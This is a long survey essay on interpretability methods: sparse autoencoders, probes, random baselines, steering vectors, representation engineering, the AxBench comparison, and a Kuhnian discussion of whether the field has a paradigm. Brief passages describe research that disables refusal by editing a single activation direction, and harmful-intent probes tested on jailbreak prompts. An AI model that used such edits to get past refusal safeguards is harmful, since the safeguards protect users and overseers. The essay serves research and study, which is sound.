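Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reached a similar result on a single, more practical task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on probes that detect when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained the probes on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some harmful requests contained jailbreaks, texts designed to trick a model into complying. Some harmless requests quoted a harmful one but only asked for something innocuous, such as its word count. The jailbreaks and harmless tasks in the test set did not appear in training.

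Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features, the probe did well on requests like those in training but clearly worse on the new ones. The SAEs had learned mainly from ordinary text, so the team also trained them on conversations, but this closed only about half of the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when given the SAE's reconstruction x′ instead of the activation x. The SAE had therefore lost information about harmful intent that choosing better features could not have restored.

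The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. While examining SAE features, Smith and colleagues had noticed that harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Removing these differences before the comparison also stopped the ordinary probes from relying on them. The experiment and other negative results led the team to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They wrote that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but they did not say that everyone should abandon them.

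Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that critics misinterpret such tests, because even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiments tested whether a classifier generalises better when it relies on a few sensible concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs in particular. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. But the objection doesn't explain why the reconstruction lost information about harmful intent, and someone who has labels and wants a detector should still start with an ordinary probe.

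### What random networks and random features can do

Researchers have also tested whether SAE features show what a model has learned. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers. Zhang and Bowman used the same control for probes in 2018. For comparison, Heap and colleagues also fed a trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

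They then scored the features automatically, as researchers usually do with dictionaries too large to read. A language model wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marks in other texts correctly showed where the feature was active. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the version with random word vectors scored near chance. In the smallest model, the random networks scored lower than the trained one, which agrees with what Bricken and colleagues had found for a single layer.

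Random weights can give this result because they preserve structure in the text. If a word vector is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz with most entries of z equal to zero, then a random matrix W turns it into

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active. An SAE can therefore find a clean feature for the word "trainers" even in an untrained network.

A closer look did separate the networks. For each feature, Heap and colleagues measured how its activation was spread over different tokens. If token t accounts for a share pₜ of the total, the spread is the entropy

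H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A feature that is active on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that is equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained networks the entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks the features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The study shows that a high average interpretability score does not prove that an SAE has found something the model learned. But given the difference in entropy, it does not show that SAEs learn nothing from trained models, and an earlier title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggested more than the evidence supports.

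Korznikov and colleagues put the randomness in the SAE instead of the language model. They began with artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 out of 3,200 features, some of them much rarer than others. They measured the reconstruction by its explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − average ‖x − x′‖² / average ‖x − mean of x‖²

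All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. Rare features seem especially easy to miss, which may be why Templeton and colleagues could not find a feature for every London borough.

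In a second experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that were partly random. In one, the feature directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. This version nearly matched the ordinary SAEs in reconstruction (0.79 against 0.85), automatic interpretability scores (0.87 against 0.90) and the accuracy of probes on single features (0.69 against 0.72). It did about as well as they did on a test of whether changing features edits one fact about a city without changing others (0.73 against 0.72).

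These directions are less random than the comparison suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could still move the directions much closer to learned ones than chance would. With completely fixed random directions, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. Those two measures can distinguish learned features from random ones, though less sharply than one would like. Probing with a single feature could not, because at one setting fixed random directions reached 0.70, the same as the trained SAE. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

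Hewitt and Liang raised the same problem for probes in 2019 with their control tasks. Researchers who evaluate SAEs are now rediscovering how much a flexible tool can achieve by itself, and are responding with similar baselines. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a judgment on the method itself, and offer their random versions as a minimum test for new designs.

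### Finding concepts nobody was looking for

Probes need labels, so a researcher can only probe for a property she has already thought of. SAEs are trained without labels, which many of their defenders see as their main advantage. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that a linear probe will naturally outperform an SAE when someone supplies clean examples of a human concept. The model may use a slightly different concept, and an SAE might find that concept even though it fits the labels less well.

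Some evidence supports this use. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of the disputed sentences were in fact ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, the result differed from the label for 25% of them. The true error rate may be lower, since native speakers disagreed with only 13% of the labels in an earlier check. Where the vote contradicted the label, the feature was more accurate than an ordinary probe, which had been trained on the faulty labels.

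Another feature distinguished text written by ChatGPT from human text, but it mainly responded to full stops. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In both cases, the researchers later found that an ordinary probe could have led them to the same discovery. On the grammar data, an ordinary probe also disagreed with the labels mostly on sentences that really were ungrammatical. The probe for ChatGPT's writing scored highest on punctuation when they ran it on other text. SAEs still have two advantages over probes. They can split a classifier's decision into several features, while a probe gives one direction, and for some models, descriptions of the features are already available online.

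Marks sees more value in another use, removing an influence that a researcher knows about but can't isolate with data. His example is a classifier that predicts professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender. If the training examples never separate gender from profession, no probe can learn the difference from them. But a person can read descriptions of the features the classifier uses and switch off those that concern gender. Marks and his colleagues had done this successfully, though he acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

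Researchers still use SAEs in 2026, but they make more modest claims about them than in 2024. The survey by Barez and colleagues has a chapter on methods for extracting features, with sections on features that are never active, duplicate each other, absorb each other or change when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start. Smith and colleagues doubt that a model has one true set of concepts for an SAE to find, but still recommend SAEs for investigating unexplained behaviour. In the comments under their post, several people compared SAEs to clustering, a family of older methods that group data without using labels. Such methods often suggest good hypotheses, which researchers then have to test in other ways.

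For example, Solinsky and Pakhomov removed SAE features from Pythia-70m and inferred that the model marks plural nouns but not singular ones. A probe trained on the labels "singular" and "plural" finds a single direction between the two, which makes them look like equal opposites. But Yao and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in a larger Pythia model by looking at individual neurons, a method researchers had used since 2015.

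## From word-vector arithmetic to steering

Researchers can also use a direction to steer a model, which means controlling what it writes by adding a vector in that direction to its activations while it runs. The vector arithmetic behind steering became popular in 2013, four years before the Transformer appeared.

### King, man and woman

That year Mikolov and colleagues at Google published word2vec, a method that learns one vector for each word from the words that tend to appear near it. They found that the difference between two vectors often represented the relation between the words. To complete "man is to woman as king is to …", they calculated

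king − man + woman

and looked for the word whose vector was most similar to the result. The famous answer is "queen". Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that word2vec popularised this kind of analysis but did not introduce it, since studies from 2009 to 2012 had used similar methods on older kinds of word vector.

A small example with invented vectors shows both how the method works and what critics disliked about it. If "king" is (10, 6), "man" is (2, 6) and "woman" is (2, 4), the result is (10, 4). The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones:

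| Word | Vector | Similarity to the result | Similarity to "king" |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (10, 6) | 0.99 | 1 |
| queen | (10, 1) | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| woman | (2, 4) | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| man | (2, 6) | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The word most similar to the result is "king" itself. Researchers normally excluded the three words in the question from the possible answers, which leaves "queen". In 2016 Tal Linzen, who later edited grammatical number in BERT with Hao, criticised the method because its success could depend on which words were neighbours. In the example, "queen" is already the closest other word to "king", so choosing the nearest neighbour of "king" gives the right answer without any arithmetic. Linzen proposed simple baselines like this to show how much the arithmetic contributes.

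Other critics questioned what the vectors represented. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a 2017 analysis by Mimno and Thompson, which found that the vectors were not spread evenly in all directions and that their geometry depended heavily on how common a word was. Two words could therefore have similar vectors partly because they were equally common. Participants in a 2016 workshop on evaluating word vectors also noted that some of the vectors' interesting properties had little to do with how well a model using them performed. NLP researchers soon had the same problem with probes, which can find properties that a model does not use.

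### Adding a difference to a running model

The calculation for "queen" is the same as king + (woman − man), which means starting from one vector and adding a difference between two others. Steering does this with activations. A researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, for example cheerful and gloomy ones, and saves the activations at one layer. She then subtracts one average from the other:

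v = average of h for the first set − average of h for the second set

While the model answers a new prompt, she changes the activation h at that layer, usually at every token:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model the other way. The later layers run as usual.

The four noun vectors from the first section show why averages help. The plurals "keys" and "dogs" average (0.6, 0.8), and the singulars "key" and "dog" average (−0.6, −0.8). The difference is (1.2, 1.6), and adding it to "key", (1.0, −2.0), gives (2.2, −0.4), the vector for "keys". If the researcher had compared only "keys" with "dog", the difference would have been (4.4, −0.8). Adding that to "key" also makes it plural, but raises its score from 2 to 6 on the direction that separates objects from animals. The two sets of prompts should therefore be alike in everything except the property she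 wants to change.

A word-vector analogy ends when someone looks up the nearest word, whereas a steering vector affects the model's later layers and the text it generates. Unlike the analogies, steering is therefore an intervention, and it lets the researcher see directly whether the model's behaviour depends on the vector.

By 2022, NLP researchers had been controlling language models' output by changing their activations for several years. In 2018, for example, they used a probe to edit an LSTM's hidden states, and in 2019 they set the values of neurons in translation models. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues published a method for finding what they called steering vectors. They used gradient descent to search for a vector that made GPT-2 produce a chosen sentence when added to its hidden states. They could then do arithmetic with these vectors, for instance to turn a negative review into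 a positive one.

Turner and colleagues described a simpler method in forum posts in 2023. They took the difference between the model's activations on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and added it to the activations for other text. This needs no search, so anyone who can run the model can try it in minutes. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace both methods back to word-vector analogies, along with "task vectors", which apply the same arithmetic to a model's weights. NLP researchers published steering vectors first, and the newer community contributed a much faster way to find them.

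### Representation engineering

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) brought the reading and steering of activations together under a new name. They presented it as a top-down alternative to mechanistic interpretability, which they saw as bottom-up because it starts with neurons and circuits. They took the contrast from neuroscience, where some researchers explain thinking by the connections between neurons and others by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. They also doubted that circuits could ever fully explain a neural network, partly because some networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers.

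"Representation Engineering" used a method called linear artificial tomography (LAT) to find a direction for truthfulness. LAT asks a model to consider how truthful various statements are and saves the activation at the last token. It subtracts these activations from each other in pairs, then uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences vary most. A new statement's score is the dot product of its activation with that direction. Finding the direction takes only about 5 to 128 texts and no labels, but the paper did use some labels to choose the layer and to tell which end of the direction meant "true".

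They changed an activation h with a vector v in three ways:

adding or subtracting: h′ = h ± v

amplifying: h′ = h + sign(h · v) v

removing: h′ = h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) v

Turner and colleagues used the first operation, and Elazar and colleagues applied the last one repeatedly in 2021 to erase grammatical properties from BERT.

In one of their experiments, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters completed more than 100 well-known quotations, and it did so word for word 89.3% of the time. They then found a direction that separated famous opening lines of books from invented ones. Subtracting this direction lowered exact completions of the quotations to 37.9%, while accuracy on a test of the dates of historical events fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%. As a control, they shuffled the vector's entries to make an edit of the same size in an arbitrary direction, which lowered exact completions only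 to 87.4%.

Yonatan Belinkov called the paper by Zou and colleagues "important work" on social media, but complained that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he meant direct precedents and improved baselines. The paper's references partly support his complaint. Zou and colleagues don't claim to have invented steering, and they cite word2vec, the sentiment neuron, the edits to Othello-GPT and the activation addition of Turner and colleagues as research they build on. But when they name linear probing as one way to find a direction, they don't cite Alain and Bengio, Belinkov's own work on probes, or the studies in which Giulianelli and Elazar tested probes by intervention. Their review of related work also omits the steering vectors of Subramani and colleagues.

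The overlap extends to specific examples. To show that they could make a model fairer, Zou and colleagues weakened its tendency to link "she" with "nurse", a stereotype that Vig and colleagues had traced through GPT-2 three years earlier.

Zou and colleagues also wrote that the neuroscientific view they preferred "currently has no analogue in machine learning". This is hard to accept, since NLP researchers had studied the geometry of representations for years, and Zou and colleagues themselves use word-vector arithmetic to illustrate structure in representations. The forum post *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering* notes that training a linear classifier on activations is an extremely well-known technique, and that it seems to read concepts just as well as Zou and colleagues' method in their own comparison, though the post cautions against concluding much from a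 single experiment.

Zou and colleagues did not regard their work as mechanistic interpretability, so it is an awkward example of that field ignoring its predecessors. Saphra and Wiegreffe nevertheless use Belinkov's complaint to illustrate the conflict between the two communities. The example fits better now, because later definitions of the field include steering vectors. The work by Zou and colleagues was new mostly in its range of applications. They looked for honesty, emotion and the pursuit of power in chat models with up to 70 billion parameters, whereas earlier NLP studies had mainly looked for grammar, sentiment or gender.

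### A direction that controls refusal

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that, in a range of open chat models, whether the model refuses a request depends largely on a single direction in its activations. By changing the activations along this direction, they could make a model answer requests it would normally refuse, or refuse requests it would normally answer. This is among the clearest evidence that a direction can cause a model's behaviour and not just correlate with it. Refusal also covers many topics, so the result was more surprising than finding a direction for singular and plural.

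The result leaves most of the mechanism unexplained. A model has to recognise that a request is harmful before it refuses. In the terms of the first section, the result shows that the model uses this information, but not how the network computes it and passes it on. Nanda co-wrote the study, which shows how far leading mechanistic interpretability researchers had adopted methods that do not require identifying a circuit.

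### Putting the methods side by side

By 2025 researchers had many ways to find a steering direction, but little evidence about which worked best. In 2024 Anthropic had demonstrated SAE features with a version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in all its answers, but had not checked whether telling the model to do so would have worked as well. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AxBench*, to make such comparisons. The group included Geiger and Potts, who had helped develop interchange interventions.

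They used two layers from each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, that Google had trained to follow instructions. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the automatically written descriptions of SAE features. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote responses containing each concept, and Gemma supplied ordinary responses. Each concept had 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without.

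The first task, detection, was to tell whether a text contains the concept. The test texts included hard cases in which a related word had a different meaning. For the concept of river banks, a hard case might mention a bank that lends money. Wu and colleagues measured success by AUROC.

The second task was steering. The model answered ordinary instructions while a method tried to work the concept into the answer. Another language model then gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

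score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer that gets 2, 2 and 1 points on the three criteria scores 1.5 overall, but a 0 on any criterion makes the overall score 0. An answer that is full of the concept but unrelated to the question therefore scores 0. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

Several of the methods need a short explanation. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding small trainable matrices to its weights, while LoReFT trains a small edit to its activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, trains a single direction for both tasks at once. Wu and colleagues had the resources to test full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts, and only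 in the smaller model. These are the results, with steering scores averaged over the two layers of each model:

| Method | Detection, both models | Steering, Gemma 2 2B | Steering, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
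| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Principal component of positive examples | 0.652 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.912 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – | – |

Prompting steered best overall. LoReFT did about as well in the smaller model, but prompting was far ahead of every other method in the larger one. The difference in means, the simplest way to find a direction, did better than SAE features on both tasks, but it steered far less well than fine-tuning. ReFT-r1 came closest to the fine-tuned models, so a single direction can do much better than 0.24 if training optimises it for steering as well as detection. Both ReFT-r1 and the difference in means steered better from the earlier layer of each model than from the later one. For every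 steering method, stronger steering made the model follow instructions less well.

The detection scores are not very impressive, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 and the best methods that read activations beat it by less than 0.03. Most of the concepts evidently came with telltale words. LAT, Zou and colleagues' method, did much worse than an ordinary probe, which supports the doubt in the forum post. But this was not quite the original method, because Wu and colleagues paired its examples at random and did not prompt the model to think about the concept.

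The linear probe was nearly the best detector and one of the worst ways to steer. A simple case shows how this can happen. Let c be 1 if a text contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and let n be unrelated variation that affects both entries of the activation:

h = (c + n, n)

The direction (1, −1) detects the concept perfectly, because its dot product with h is always c. But adding (1, −1) to an activation also lowers the second entry, which the concept never does. The difference in means is (1, 0) if n averages out, which is exactly the change the concept makes. A probe learns the direction that best separates the examples, which may not be the direction along which the model represents the concept.

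The benchmark was somewhat unfair to SAEs. An automatic process wrote the descriptions of their features, and it tends to pick up single words and miss more abstract concepts. If a description is wrong, steering with that feature adds the wrong concept, while every other method learns from examples written to match the description. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions partly explain the poor results. To reduce the problem, they used the training labels to choose the feature that best detected each concept. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

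### SAE features chosen with labels

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026), a partial rebuttal, argues that SAE features steer much better with accurate labels, and that researchers can get these from texts people have already labelled. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users ask questions on subjects such as cooking, law or physics and add tags such as "baseball".

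For each feature in two layers of Gemma 2 9B, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active. If the share passed a threshold, they counted this as a prediction that the post had a certain tag. They then scored how well the feature and the tag matched:

match = 2TP / (2TP + w · FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct predictions, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of tagged posts that the feature missed. With their settings, w is about 10 for a tag that appears on 1% of posts, so each false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

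They then steered the model by fixing each chosen feature at a high value. On several forums, the average overall score was about as high as the LoRA score from AxBench. Prompting still did better overall, but steering scored nearly as high on concept presence alone, which it had not done with the automatic descriptions. When Jørgensen and Hansen skipped the step that checked a feature's effect on the output, the results were only slightly worse. Features that matched a tag in the forum posts therefore usually made the model write about the same subject, even though the match was only a correlation.

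In one example, with a feature for alcohol fixed at a high value, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking, which earned a good score of 1.5. Asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered towards China wrote a guide to Beijing and scored 0. The judge could be too strict. It gave no points for the concept when a feature labelled "cavalry" made the model write about a horse instead of a chicken. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher ratings than the judge, without clearly favouring either method.

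Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison with LoRA is limited because they took the LoRA score from AxBench, where Wu and colleagues had measured it on different concepts and layers. Prompting also scored higher on the forum tags than on the old descriptions, probably because the tags were easier to understand, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. A fair test would train LoRA and compute the difference in means for the same tags.

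The selection of features may also explain why labels helped Jørgensen and Hansen but not Wu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues tested all 500 concepts and used labels to find the best SAE feature for each, even if the SAE had not learned that concept well. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 pairs of feature and tag that matched best. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, and write that AxBench used the same strength for all of them, but the AxBench paper describes choosing the strength separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen could not successfully steer another model, Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs.

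### What the labels are for

Researchers promoted SAEs partly because they learn features without labels. The rebuttal is consistent with this, since Google trained the SAEs without labels and Jørgensen and Hansen used tags only to choose and name the features. But someone who wants to steer a model towards a known subject needs labelled texts even with an SAE, and she can use those texts to compute a difference in means directly, without training an SAE first. In AxBench, generating the examples for a concept cost less than a cent.

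When researchers use labels to choose SAE features, they should compare the result with other methods that use the same labels. Otherwise, they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the SAE and how much from the labels. Jørgensen and Hansen describe an SAE as a set of linear probes with unknown labels, which connects it to older research. In 2019, Dalvi and colleagues used labelled text to find which neurons represented a property. Researchers who choose SAE features with labels do something similar, then test their choice by steering.

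The best reason to steer a model may be to test whether a feature's label is right. A feature can match the tag "baseball" because of some peculiarity of the forum, but if fixing it at a high value makes the model write about baseball in answers to unrelated questions, the label is probably right. Jørgensen and Hansen recommend SAEs for this kind of research but not for controlling models in products, because they regard steering as "an exercise in controlled damage".

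Neither study tests the claim that SAEs can find concepts nobody thought to look for. Wu and colleagues started from a list of descriptions, and Jørgensen and Hansen from the tags that forum users had chosen. To test that claim, researchers would have to start from behaviour they can't yet explain and measure whether people with SAEs find the cause more often than people with only prompts and probes.

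## Whether the field is a paradigm in Kuhn's sense

Some researchers describe the disappointing results with SAEs as a crisis, while others say mechanistic interpretability is still "pre-paradigmatic". Both terms come from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science. The dispute bears on whether the field is new, because people who use old methods may still have new basic concepts and new standards for what counts as a solved problem.

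### What Kuhn meant

Kuhn used "paradigm" for an achievement that a scientific community accepts as a model of how to pose and solve problems. One of his examples is Newton's *Opticks*, which taught that light consists of particles and led physicists to look for the pressure these particles exert on solid bodies. A paradigm must be original enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them many problems to solve. Because students learn from the same examples, they share concepts, methods and standards and rarely argue about fundamentals later.

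Before a field has its first paradigm, it consists of competing schools. In the early eighteenth century, there were almost as many theories of electricity as important experimenters. Some researchers who thought of electricity as a fluid tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Franklin's explanation of how the jar worked became the best argument for his theory. Most researchers then accepted the theory, although it could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. A new tool can help produce a paradigm, but researchers also need an account of what the tool shows and which experiments are worth doing next.

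Kuhn called research within a paradigm normal science. Scientists measure important quantities more precisely, compare predictions with observations, and extend the theory to new cases. Sometimes they find an anomaly, a result that contradicts what the paradigm led them to expect. Most anomalies do no lasting damage to the paradigm. For sixty years, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the Earth. Few people seriously doubted the theory, and in 1750 Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics.

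A crisis begins when an anomaly resists solution for so long that leading researchers make it their main concern. They propose partial solutions that do not fit together, until they no longer agree on what the paradigm is. Normal science may still solve the problem, researchers may leave it to a later generation, or a new paradigm may replace the old one. Kuhn described this last outcome as reconstructing the field "from new fundamentals".

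Kuhn admitted that his distinction between the periods before and after a first paradigm was "much too schematic", since each of the early competing schools also has something like a paradigm. Shared ideas within one group therefore do not prove that a whole field has one. He also suggested that historians might detect a revolution by a change in what researchers cite. The newcomers' reading lists that began in 2021 or 2022 look like such a change, but people who did not know the older work would have produced the same lists.

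### An inherited paradigm, two waves and a crisis

Lee Sharkey, who helped introduce SAEs to the field, argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that the field inherited almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of thinking through networks of simple connected units. These include the ideas that a network spreads a representation over many neurons and that several representations can overlap. Researchers who look for the inputs that most activate a neuron are repeating what Hubel and Wiesel did with cats' brains in 1959. Switching off part of a model resembles cooling part of a brain to silence it.

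Kuhn's book offers some support for this argument, because he made an exception for fields such as biochemistry, which arose from already mature specialties and so did not have to find a first paradigm. But the exception applies only if the parent field is mature, and Sharkey himself says that computational neuroscience has not made much progress because brains are hard to study.

Within the inherited paradigm, he distinguishes two "waves", each with its own smaller set of concepts and standards. The first ran from about 2012 to 2021. Many people doubted that deep networks contained any structure worth interpreting, so showing it was a contribution in itself. Researchers in this wave struggled with polysemantic neurons. The second wave began in 2022 with the study of superposition in small networks, and researchers soon adopted SAEs, although neuroscientists already knew both the idea and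 the method.

The history of polysemantic neurons shows why it can be hard to say who discovered something. Sharkey writes that Nguyen and colleagues identified them in deep networks in 2016, and that neuroscientists had observed similar cells perhaps as early as 1998. Olah was the first to stress, in 2018, how serious a problem they were for interpretability. Kuhn described a similar history for oxygen, which Priestley collected but took for a form of ordinary air, and which Lavoisier later recognised as a distinct substance. Kuhn concluded that nobody can assign such a discovery to one person at one moment, because it requires recognising both that something exists and what it is. Some of the arguments between NLP and mechanistic interpretability researchers over who came first may be impossible to settle for the same reason.

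By 2025, the second wave had anomalies of its own. Researchers still lacked a satisfactory definition of a feature. Small SAE dictionaries missed some features, larger dictionaries split features into narrower ones, and nobody could explain why features had particular geometric arrangements. Tests on practical tasks gave mixed results. Sharkey thinks a crisis began that year and calls Smith and colleagues' negative results "the straw that broke the camel's back".

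This resembles Kuhn's description of a crisis in some ways, since researchers were questioning basic assumptions and proposing partial repairs that did not fit together. But his examples come from paradigms with a long record of solved problems. Researchers had used SAEs on language models for only about two years, and had just begun to make strong comparisons with simpler methods. The disappointment could also mean that they adopted SAEs before testing them properly.

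The two waves also leave out most NLP work, including probes, studies of BERT's attention heads, and Vig's and Geiger's interventions. Sharkey traces interventions to neuroscience, which is reasonable as a distant origin, but Vig and colleagues took theirs from statistics.

He concedes that the answer depends on which larger field one has in mind. If mechanistic interpretability is seen as part of machine learning, it could "very validly" count as pre-paradigmatic, because its members still have to persuade other machine learning researchers to accept a common set of facts, concepts and practices.

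Some replies to Sharkey question whether interpretability inherited its ideas from neuroscience. One commenter with a background in neuroscience pointed out that the shared ideas mostly date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped much more. Hinton, for example, worked for a time in a psychology department. The same commenter noted that scientists in nearly every field turn things up or down to see what happens, so interpretability researchers would have thought of removing neurons without help from neuroscience. Using dimensionality reduction to search for cycles in activations is a more specific parallel, so it is better evidence of inheritance.

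In another reply, the author asked whether mechanistic interpretability is separate from other research on explaining machine learning models. He or she objected that the name had set Olah's work apart from methods with known weaknesses, but that the newer methods kept failing in the same ways. Comparisons with random networks support part of this objection, since probes, learned interventions and SAEs have all appeared to find structure in untrained models. These comparisons don't show that all interpretability research is one field, because different fields can make the same mistake.

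### Which ideas could serve as a paradigm?

One of Sharkey's critics suggested saying that "mech interp lacks good paradigms", a view the critic had defended in an earlier post. In that post, the critic argued that a good paradigm must be supported by evidence, apply widely, and lead to further research. Three ideas come closest to meeting these requirements.

Elhage and colleagues' description of a Transformer as a sum of paths is the most secure. It follows from the design of the model, applies to Transformers trained on any subject, and led to much of the research on circuits. But it describes a model at too low a level to answer many of the questions people care about, much as a complete account of an animal's chemistry would leave us unsure what the animal was trying to do.

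The linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent properties as directions, is harder to test. When researchers fail to find a direction, they can blame the model, the examples or the labels. Linear probes failed on Othello-GPT until Nanda and colleagues changed the labels. The hypothesis explains that success well, but it did not predict which labels would work. Researchers have also found properties that models represent as circles rather than single directions.

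Superposition has generated the most research, although much of the evidence for it is indirect. Polysemantic neurons have other possible causes, and an SAE can produce readable features without recovering the ones the model uses. Suppose a model represents animals by the length of their legs and tails. An SAE might learn one feature for giraffes, one for dogs and one for snakes, and miss the two properties that the model combines. These features would be easy to interpret, even though they only divide the animals into groups.

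All three candidates are general ideas, but for Kuhn a concrete achievement comes before the theories and rules that people draw from it. By that standard, the circuit Wang and colleagues found for choosing a name may be a better candidate. It gave researchers a problem, a method and criteria for judging the answer, and Sutter and colleagues later used the same kind of sentence to test nonlinear maps. This is how a paradigm begins to work, but only for research on circuits. Researchers working on SAEs, probes or steering have their own exemplary studies, and none of these groups has displaced the others.

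### Exploration and benchmarks

Researchers in a field without an agreed paradigm also have to decide how to judge new work. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn argue that interpretability researchers are still working out what their goals should be, so they need room for qualitative exploration. They worry that fixed metrics would make people improve existing ideas instead of trying new ones.

But benchmarks can also protect new ideas. Without a common test, well-known groups get attention for whatever they publish, while others have to justify every assumption. The history of SAEs gives some support to this concern. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge model helped make them popular without any comparison with prompting. Wu and colleagues later made that comparison in AxBench, which took a few months and a small budget. A period of exploration also may not end by itself. In 1995, Noam Chomsky presented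 his Minimalist approach to grammar as a "program" instead of a theory, and linguists still describe it that way.

Kuhn's account of oxygen contains a good example of what Olah and Jermyn fear. Chemists tested the quality of air by mixing two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide over water and measuring the gas that remained. Ordinary air left about one volume, and worse air left more. Nearly pure oxygen also left about one volume, so both Priestley and Lavoisier first identified it as ordinary air. Almost all the gas disappeared only when Priestley later added much more nitric oxide. The standard test had hidden the discovery because chemists designed it on the assumption that no gas could be better than ordinary air. Kuhn still thought research would be impossible without standard tests.

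AxBench has a similar weakness, because a method gets no credit for finding concepts outside the benchmark's list. A reasonable compromise is to let people explore freely but expect them to compare a tool with simpler methods once they claim it works. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a co-author of AxBench, says he wants the field to remain creative and chaotic. He also asks for stronger theory and more concrete improvements to models, partly to win over sceptical colleagues.

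### A definition by kind of explanation

The field might have a distinctive kind of explanation even if it has no single paradigm. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field as the study of explanations of neural networks that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

- **Model-level:** the explanation concerns the network itself and not the larger system around it. It covers why a model makes "are" probable, but not how a chatbot combines the model with a search engine.
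- **Ontic:** the things it refers to really exist. Someone who said that the aether had pushed a pen off a desk would be giving a causal explanation, but not an ontic one, because there is no aether.
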